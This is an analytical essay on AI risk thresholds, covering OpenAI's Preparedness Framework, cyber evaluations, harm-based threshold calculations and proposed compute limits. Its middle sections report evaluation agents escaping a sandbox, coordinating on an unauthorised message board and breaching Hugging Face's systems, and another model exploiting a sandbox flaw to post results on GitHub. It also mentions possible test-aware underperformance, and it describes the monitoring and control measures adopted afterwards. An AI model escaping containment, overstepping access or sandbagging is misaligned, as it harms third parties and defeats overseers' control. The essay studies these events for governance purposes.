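OpenAI introduced its framework for dangerous capabilities in December 2023. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers cyber capability, biological and chemical capability, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI designed it to prevent "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. California's SB 53 uses a much lower figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, so an attack could be catastrophic under state law without reaching the scale of harm for which OpenAI designed its thresholds.

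The cyber definitions concern exploits, which are programs or techniques that take advantage of a flaw in software. A zero-day exploit uses a flaw the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed. Hardened targets are systems their owners have strengthened against attack.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do (either ability is enough) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in real attacks | Develop zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general instruction |
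| Danger | More attacks of existing kinds | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent |
| Required before release | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that match the greater danger |
| Required during development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against severe harm even if OpenAI never plans to release the model; a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate standards |

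OpenAI's High and Critical levels are closer than their names suggest. In December 2025, OpenAI explained that High included models able to develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems. A Critical model can develop such exploits, at every level of severity, in "many" systems without human help. The framework does not specify how many.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) compares the cyber thresholds of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much additional harm a model is expected to cause, while OpenAI's depend on what the model can do, so the same model could be High at OpenAI without crossing Google DeepMind's threshold. Neither Google DeepMind nor Anthropic has an equivalent of Critical, so either could release a model that OpenAI would call Critical without having promised any special safeguards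 for it.

### Who decides, and the competitor clause

OpenAI first runs automated tests. It has chosen scores on these tests that suggest a model may have reached a threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders, which can also ask for deeper studies such as testing by outside experts. The group considers all the evidence, not only the scores, and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The framework does not require anyone outside OpenAI to agree with the decision.

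The standard for safeguards is also a matter of judgement. OpenAI's rule for High models is to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, objects that this rule would fit any level of danger. A vague rule can adapt to new kinds of attack, but outsiders can hardly use it to show that a company has done too little.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, the staff responsible for this work, in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI says the team remains.

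The framework allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. Any adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

The reasoning is that a safeguard prevents little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a competitor's block 50 per cent. If the competitor's model is equally capable and equally easy to obtain, most attackers whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI could relax its safeguards to block only 60 per cent and still claim to be more protective. But the argument fails if the competitor's model is weaker, more expensive or available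 only to selected customers, because OpenAI would then be giving attackers help they could not easily get elsewhere.

The requirement to keep safeguards stronger than the competitor's limits a race to the bottom but does not prevent one. If the competitor later weakens its safeguards to 30 per cent, OpenAI's minimum falls too. Only the condition about overall risk would then constrain OpenAI, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

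A competitor's behaviour can also affect OpenAI's decisions without this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. Under the framework, the clause's conditions, such as a public announcement, do not apply to this judgement. A competitor with weak safeguards could therefore lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without any visible change in its rules.

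Still, the clause is narrower than Anthropic's change of February 2026. Anthropic gave up its general pledge to pause because competitors might not follow, whereas OpenAI must show that a competitor has released such a model before using the clause. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its August and September announcements about Astra, its first Critical model.

### Test results before July 2026

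OpenAI's models improved quickly at capture-the-flag exercises, in which a participant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. GPT-5 scored 27 per cent in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach High. As a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High on 5 February 2026.

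Capture-the-flag exercises are usually short, while a real intrusion involves many steps that depend on one another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, therefore uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. A model first completed all 32 steps in April 2026, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a newer checkpoint (a version saved during a model's development) succeeded in 6 of 10.

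Two equally capable models could easily differ by this much over ten attempts each, so the two results do not prove that success rates doubled in a month. They do show that models had begun to complete a long attack without help. If every step were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model would need to succeed at about 96.3 per cent of steps to finish 30 per cent of the time:

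0.963^32 ≈ 0.30

To complete the attack 60 per cent of the time, a model would need to succeed at about 98.4 per cent of steps. A small gain in reliability at each step can therefore produce a large gain in completed attacks, so it is hard to tell from a model's failures how close it is to succeeding.

The same arithmetic works in the defenders' favour. If defenders had a 5 per cent chance of stopping the attack at each step, a model that finished 60 per cent of its undefended attempts would finish only about 12 per cent:

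0.60 × 0.95^32 ≈ 0.12

Tests on a simulated network cannot measure that chance in a real company, where staff may notice an intruder, disconnect machines or change passwords. Anterola and colleagues note that tests on the institute's range also use a fixed way into the network, so they do not measure how often a model would get in at all. Anterola and colleagues consider the range the best public measure of this kind of ability but not a direct estimate of success in real crime. Estimating expected harm from such results requires further assumptions about attackers and their targets.

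The institute also found, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), that the newest models were above the earlier trend on its cyber tasks. On METR's broader set of software tasks, it estimated that the length of task a model completes 80 per cent of the time doubles about every 4.2 months. At that rate, task length would roughly triple in seven months, the time between OpenAI's first High model and its first Critical one. The gap between the two levels was supposed to give the company time to prepare, but at this pace it gave little.

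### The intrusion into Hugging Face

During an evaluation called ExploitGym, which tests whether models can develop exploits, OpenAI's agents escaped from their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI found four days later that its agents had probably carried it out.

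In an independent investigation published in August, METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation was scored, and less at stealing the answers. Safeguards against malicious users would have been of limited use, because the attack came from the agents themselves.

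OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on major reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

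OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the incident. If so, the company had suitable safeguards but did not use them where the danger arose.

This problem is partly built into capability testing. To find out what a determined attacker could get from a model, the Preparedness Framework calls for testing a version that almost never refuses a dangerous request, with the strongest settings and the best available supporting software. The developer therefore tests the model with some of its usual restraints removed, before knowing how dangerous it is. If the strictest precautions apply only after the results are in, the tests take place without those precautions.

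Some of the framework's safeguards apply during development, before a model is released. But these safeguards depend on the level OpenAI assigns, and in July OpenAI had misjudged the model's abilities. A development rule based on the same mistaken estimate would also have taken effect too late.

One solution is to treat an untested model as if it had already reached the next level. OpenAI had adopted this principle for planning in December 2025 but did not monitor every test. Applying it fully would be expensive and would delay useful work, including safety research. After the incident, OpenAI tightened its security and had to move safety work to the new environments before that work could continue.

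An earlier incident suggests that the problem extends beyond cyber tests. OpenAI describes an internal evaluation in which a model had to improve the training of a small language model. The task instructions told it to report its results only on the company's Slack, but the public benchmark's own instructions asked for them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, then got past its containment and posted the results on GitHub, which did little harm.

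### The first Critical model

On 7 August, less than a month after the intrusion, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Astra played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical for Astra | It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls and monitors all of Astra's use of tools |
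| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in some training | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning remains on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run | New safety and security requirements apply to it |
| 1 September | OpenAI declares Astra Critical | It judges the safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins the rollout as GPT-6 Astra | It limits advanced cyber features to selected testers |

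OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google Chrome that runs web programs. On this test, Astra clearly outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and discovered two zero-day flaws. In expert-led assessments, it took over a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account.

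These results are strong, but a browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI either relied on unpublished evidence or chose the stricter label when in doubt. In both cases, it accepted delays and restrictions that it might have avoided by reading its definition more narrowly.

The threshold caused only part of the delay. OpenAI links the two-week pause in training mainly to the Hugging Face incident, which would have required action whatever level Astra had reached. The clearest effects of the Critical finding were extra security and monitoring during Astra's development and limits on its cyber features at release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards could also interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

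Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, equal to Astra's failure rate in the tests, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has further layers of protection, such as classifiers and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts. Even so, the calculation shows why refusals alone would be a weak safeguard for a Critical model.

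OpenAI also simulated the conditions of the Hugging Face incident, with decoy systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that later models will behave as well. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI held back the next Astra model because it did not stay within the scope of its tasks.

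Whether OpenAI followed its framework is debatable. The framework requires a halt to further development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI published new security requirements in August and paused the Astra work that did not meet them, while other work continued. This would comply if the new requirements met a Critical standard, which OpenAI itself judged. OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Instead, it declared Astra Critical under the April 2025 definitions and announced in the same post that the safeguards were good enough. The rollout began two days later, leaving outsiders almost no time to examine the decision.

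In practice, the Critical level triggered extra safeguards, which OpenAI chose while preparing the model for release. The level could instead have served as a ceiling until OpenAI had written and tested a general standard.

### Checks before release

OpenAI said on 18 August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, but it appears not to have published a new version by the end of November. In May it had published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), which explains how the company complies with American and European law and describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. OpenAI has since changed many of its practices through individual announcements.

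The largest change is in monitoring. Small detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computation as the work being monitored. If staff receive an urgent alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

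OpenAI tested the new system on the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. The system produced an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have stopped the agents about an hour after the escape. But this was a fairly easy test, because OpenAI built the system after the incident and knew what it had to detect.

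On 20 September, a model in training used an error in the network's settings to reach the internet. Containment had failed again, but the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. According to a Chinese report, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, and has since built a control that can stop a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order.

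OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the September incident, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. The eventual aim is a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which argues in detail from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make these arguments as rigorous for AI. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before release, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains. It also favoured training frontier models without live internet access. These measures address the problem of timing more directly than the High and Critical levels do, because a review takes place even if OpenAI has underestimated the model.

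The High and Critical levels still depend largely on OpenAI's own judgement. In November the company agreed to give four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, access to parts of its internal work. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, so at least one outside group will look at a model before release. But critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman had promised. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages, and only two of the groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI replied that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

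The agreement came in the same week as a lawsuit from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. If he is even partly right, harm during development is a recurring problem, and a threshold applied at release is poorly suited to it.

Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems, and the first threshold would concern whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI argued that common standards would let companies be cautious without losing ground to competitors, and cited the cost of its own pause in September. The competitor clause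 also addresses competitive pressure, but it does so by letting OpenAI relax its safeguards, whereas a common limit would hold its competitors to the same restraint.

OpenAI suggested using perplexity, among other measures, to set the thresholds. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a developer can calculate it during training. But it reflects a model's average error, which is a poor predictor of particular abilities such as cyber capability. Hooker found the same weakness in scaling laws.

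## Deriving a threshold from a tolerable amount of harm

OpenAI and Anthropic define their thresholds mainly by what a model can do, and do not state how much risk they will accept. Alternatively, a regulator or developer can first decide how much harm is tolerable, then work out which capabilities would cause more than that.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced, according to Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). The commitments let companies define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or how people use a model. A company can therefore keep its promise without stating a probability of harm. Anterola and colleagues report that nine of the 12 company policies METR compared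 in December 2025 contained capability thresholds.

### Working back from harm to capability

Koessler and colleagues would derive a capability threshold in three steps. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as the largest acceptable increase in the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. It then builds a risk model of how an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards.

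The main argument for this method is that capabilities matter because of the harm they can lead to. A company that ignores likelihood may set a strict threshold for an unlikely harm and a lax one for a likely harm. Koessler and colleagues think companies have focused on whether a capability could cause a disaster and neglected how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. Estimating the risk could therefore tighten or loosen a threshold. Choosing the tolerable risk in advance also makes it harder for a company to accept whatever risk its finished model turns out to pose.

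The main argument against deriving a threshold from a tolerable amount of harm is that the risk estimates are unreliable. AI has caused few large incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Companies know their models, but governments know more about potential attackers, so the relevant knowledge is divided. A developer that wants to release a model can exploit the uncertainty to produce a low estimate.

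Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds but not determine them. If an estimate exceeds the risk threshold, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests, instead of stopping automatically. It could also leave a capability threshold unchanged if it had good reason to distrust the estimate or if the capability had large benefits. However, a developer could also use this discretion to disregard an estimate it dislikes.

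Choosing a baseline is also difficult. For dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks, the relevant measure is how much a model increases the risk. But if the baseline includes competitors' models, ten companies could each release a similar model and each claim to have added almost nothing, even though together they had raised the risk a great deal.

### An expected-harm calculation for cyberattacks

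In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues tried to turn the companies' differing thresholds into common minimum standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated AI research. For the first two, they start from this formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They apply it to each attack pathway, meaning a type of attack by a type of attacker, and subtract the harm that would occur without AI. The sum of the differences is the harm attributable to AI.

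For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues use a baseline of about $500 billion a year, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti made this estimate by combining surveys of victims in Britain and the United States with figures for global spending on cybersecurity. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound.

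They divide the $500 billion among ten pathways. In one of them, criminals take over a large company's network and demand a ransom. Without AI, the assumed harm is

50,000 attempts × 0.50 × $4 million = $100 billion a year.

They then assume that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, if open to the public, would lead to 10 per cent more attempts. They give these a success rate of 60 per cent, the rate at which Mythos Preview completed the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack. The added harm is

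5,000 attempts × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Calculation | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Central case | 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million | $12 billion |
| Success rate of 20 per cent, as GPT-5.5 achieved in the simulation | 5,000 × 0.20 × $4 million | $4 billion |
| Success rate of 8.4 per cent | 5,000 × 0.084 × $4 million | $1.7 billion |
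| Existing attackers also succeed 60 per cent of the time | 55,000 × 0.60 × $4 million − $100 billion | $32 billion |

The rate of 8.4 per cent also comes from Anterola and colleagues, who multiplied separate estimates for each stage of an attack. They acknowledge that their two estimates of the same quantity differ about sevenfold, and they do not resolve the difference. Their calculation counts only the additional attempts, which amounts to assuming that criminals who would have attacked anyway gain nothing from the model. The last row shows the effect of this simplification.

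The central estimate across all ten pathways is $67.9 billion a year. About 73 per cent of it comes from simpler, high-volume crimes such as phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords. The estimate is proportional to the assumed annual cost of cybercrime, so it falls to $13.6 billion if that cost is $100 billion and rises to $135.8 billion if it is $1 trillion.

The inputs for each pathway are mostly the researchers' assumptions, which they chose so that the baseline would add up to $500 billion. The inputs also leave out the help AI gives defenders. If better defences prevented three-quarters of the added harm from the simpler crimes, the total would be $30.7 billion.

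### The multiplier for how a model is released

The harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the figure for each pathway by an exposure factor, which they set at 1 for public access over the internet. Publishing the model's parameters doubles this factor, because users can then copy the model, modify it and remove its safeguards.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
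|---|---|---|
| Anyone, by downloading it | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, over the internet, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers varies because identity checks exclude most unskilled criminals but may not stop a state that poses as a legitimate company.

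Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with $1 billion, the threshold for catastrophic property damage under California's SB 53. They use it only as a rough reference because the law's threshold applies to a single incident, while their totals cover a year of many mostly small crimes. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5 per cent of what public access would create (1 ÷ 67.9).

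Under the central figures, restricting the model to vetted customers would keep the added harm below the $1 billion reference. But this conclusion depends on multipliers that nobody has measured. If the multiplier for skilled criminal groups were 0.05 instead of the assumed 0.009, the added harm would rise from $0.32 billion to about $1.05 billion, just above the reference. The finding that public access would add more than $1 billion in harm is more robust, because it holds over the whole range of baselines.

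### A cyber threshold without the dollar figure

Working backwards from a tolerable harm should now give a capability threshold. Suppose society tolerated an extra $1 billion a year from ransom attacks on large companies. The highest acceptable success rate for the additional attempts would be

$1 billion ÷ (5,000 × $4 million) = 5 per cent.

Developers could then treat a model as dangerous once it let attackers succeed more often than that. But the derivation fails when all ten pathways are included. Anterola and colleagues calculate that a public model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year in harm, almost all of it through simpler crimes, so no success rate in the simulation would bring the total below $1 billion.

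Their minimum standard would require a developer to strengthen its safeguards as soon as a model completes the simulated attack at all, with a fixed allowance of 100 million tokens per attempt. They justify this standard on the grounds that no model had done so before 2026, a change they consider important whatever the dollar figures turn out to be. Their calculation helps explain why such an ability is worrying and why access matters, but they don't derive the threshold from a tolerable amount of harm.

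To avoid relying on one lucky run, Anterola and colleagues would act only if the lower end of a confidence interval is above zero. But with the interval they specify, a single success meets this condition, however many attempts the model makes. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time would fail all of its first ten attempts in about 60 per cent of tests (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). The number of attempts therefore matters more than the confidence interval, and a developer should not be free to choose that number after seeing the results.

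### Why there is no figure for biology

Anterola and colleagues use the same formula for biological weapons but do not calculate a result. Researchers can check some assumptions about cybercrime against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there is no comparable record of how often people try, how often they succeed or how many people die. Experts can estimate these numbers, but too few attacks have occurred to test the estimates.

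An attacker would have to complete several stages, from planning to release, so the probability of success is roughly the product of the probabilities for each stage. If AI raised the chance of adequate planning from 80 to 100 per cent, the overall probability would rise by only a quarter, whereas raising the chance of completing a difficult laboratory stage from 1 to 5 per cent would multiply it by five. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, where models already score highly, and provide much less information about the practical stages.

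The closest evidence comes from trials in which Anthropic measured how much its models help people write plans. Claude Opus 4 multiplied participants' scores by 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just under the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and outsiders cannot repeat the trials. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful, possibly by chance or because it detected that it was being tested and underperformed.

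Anterola and colleagues can therefore only describe the threshold they would like. Experts would estimate how much AI improves each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates many times to reflect the uncertainty. AI would cross the threshold if the 90th percentile of the results showed, for example, a doubling in the probability of success, mainly from gains in the most difficult stages. Using a high percentile provides a safety buffer, because greater uncertainty makes the threshold easier to cross.

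### A minimum standard for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues give up on estimating harm, because faster research could increase many dangers at once and has no historical precedent. They look instead for a pace of progress that would meet the thresholds companies have adopted. Anthropic's threshold refers to twice the normal pace; OpenAI's to a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months; and Google DeepMind's to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

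If "several months" means three, the first two imply the same amount of extra progress:

Anthropic: (2 − 1) × 12 months = 12 months
OpenAI: (5 − 1) × 3 months = 12 months

Anterola and colleagues choose the less demanding of the two as the common minimum, so a company would cross the threshold if it progressed at least five times as fast as the earlier trend for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index and keep the baseline period fixed, because a steady acceleration would raise a moving baseline and might never cross the threshold.

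They test the rule on Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's version of the index rose from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 for Mythos Preview, which came out 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. Between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the index rose 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well below the limit of five.

The rule is simple to check, but it can miss a large acceleration. A company that progressed at four times the normal pace for a year would gain 36 months of extra progress, three times what the rule is meant to detect, without crossing the threshold. Four times the normal pace is also twice what Anthropic's own threshold requires. A standard that every company can already accept may be a useful first step towards cooperation, but their acceptance is not evidence that the pace below it is safe.

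### Additional harm or ability

Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its thresholds by harm. Under version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, a model reaches the cyber threshold if it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". The same phrase appears in a second threshold, which covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for people with low to medium resources. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the second threshold.

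OpenAI's High level for cyber capability, by contrast, describes operations a model can automate, which a developer can test for. To apply Google DeepMind's wording literally, the developer must also estimate how many people would attempt an attack and how much damage they would do.

These quantities can change while the model stays the same. If software makers learned to repair flaws faster, a model might drop below a harm threshold without losing any ability. This is an advantage if the estimates are good, because the rules then tighten or loosen as the danger changes. But the developer knows little about potential attackers, and "severe" has no numerical definition. In practice, the developer probably has to rely on tests of ability as well, so the two kinds of threshold may differ less than their wording suggests.

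A harm threshold also needs a rule about which safeguards the estimate can count. In the cyber calculation above, the same model adds $67.9 billion in estimated harm if it is open to the public and $0.32 billion if only vetted customers can use it. If a developer could count its own access controls, it could stay below the threshold by claiming that they work well, and those controls would then escape extra scrutiny.

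### Limits in nuclear power and aviation

According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, government agencies usually decide how much risk is acceptable in nuclear power and aviation, and companies must prove that they stay within the limit. Regulators also inspect nuclear plants and can withdraw their licences. The examples below come from Behrens and Özcan and from Koessler and colleagues.

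| Field | Event | Limit on its probability |
|---|---|---|
| American aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour |
| British nuclear power | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year; broadly acceptable below 1 in a million |
| American nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
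| French nuclear power | Damage to the reactor core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

The aviation limit would allow such a failure about once a century in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year. Between the two British limits, a nuclear operator must reduce the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. This approach relies less on a single number, but it requires the regulator to judge each plant's case.

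The limits are less scientific than they look. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators have three main ways to choose them: observing the risks people already accept, weighing costs against benefits, and copying other industries. Most seem to have copied other industries. Limits on accidents that kill 1,000 people range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, a 100,000-fold difference. The maritime industry did weigh benefits, but measured them by company revenue. Doing the same for AI would omit benefits such as scientific discoveries and make the tolerable risk depend partly on developers' revenue.

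American nuclear regulators instead set a goal that a plant should add less than 0.1 per cent to the existing risk of accidental death or fatal cancer, as described in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online compilation. The same percentage of a $500 billion annual cybercrime baseline would let AI add $500 million a year, half the reference figure that Anterola and colleagues use. Because the baseline is uncertain, the limit could be anywhere from $100 million to $1 billion. Setting a relative limit like this one depends on measuring the existing harm as well as on values.

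### What experts and the public would accept

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, because society bears the harm. A later survey of experts by Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, found more support for sharing the decision. They invited 379 people, of whom 166 took part in September and October 2024. The invitations went to 268 members of the AI expert network of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and to 111 other AI researchers. Participants rated their agreement with 98 statements on a five-point scale. A separate public consultation collected further views.

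Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, that outsiders should be able to verify them, and that companies should disclose when they exceed one. They also worried that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds.

The survey statements concerned who should set thresholds and how, not what level of risk is acceptable. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask directly whether thresholds are a suitable tool, so the survey may have implied that they are. Jonas Schuett also helped write the earlier proposal for risk thresholds.

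*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports a survey that asked 933 Australians more directly about acceptable risk. Ninety-four per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. Eighty per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent, and a majority would accept a delay of 50 years. Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and extending lives by 20 years.

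These answers suggest that many people would choose a much stricter limit than developers do, but they are weaker evidence for any particular number. Respondents could support a long delay without giving anything up, and Noetel, who helped conduct the survey, uses the results to argue for regulation. Some of the answers also conflict. Although 94 per cent wanted aviation-level safety, only half refused a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, so many people must have asked for that level of safety without ruling out that risk.

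Noetel concludes that AI is at least 4,000 times riskier than the public would tolerate. Commercial aviation causes about 150 deaths a year, so the comparison implies an average of about 600,000 deaths a year from AI. The aviation figure comes from accidents that have happened. The AI figure depends on forecasts of a catastrophe before 2100, which experts give a 2 to 12 per cent chance, and any other risk estimate in this field has the same weakness.

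## A proposed ceiling of 10^24 operations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit concerned with human extinction from AI, argues that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that governments should stop the development that could cause it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written by four members of MIRI's governance team, contains a draft treaty that would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. This limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold and a hundredth of the one in American state laws, both of which trigger obligations for developers rather than prohibit training.

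### What the agreement would prohibit

Superintelligence here means AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent it, with these limits on training:

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval in advance, then monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
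| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Prohibited |

GPT-3 would fall in the monitored range. Llama 3.1 405B used 38 times as much compute as the ceiling allows.

Before a monitored run, the developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could later pause it if the model showed worrying abilities. Developers could use only methods on an approved list. The technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars, even for runs above the ceiling.

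People could keep using models trained before the agreement, but the limit on post-training (further training after a model's main run) would stop developers from improving those models much. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in total. If a fifth of that went to post-training, as reported, that stage used about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the proposed post-training limit.

The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms. It could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

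### Why the ceiling is below existing models

MIRI was mainly concerned with superintelligence, and it did not consider the frontier models of 2025 dangerous in that sense. It still set the ceiling far below them because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that scaling laws cannot provide this figure because they predict particular abilities poorly, as Hooker also argued, and assume that algorithms and data stay the same.

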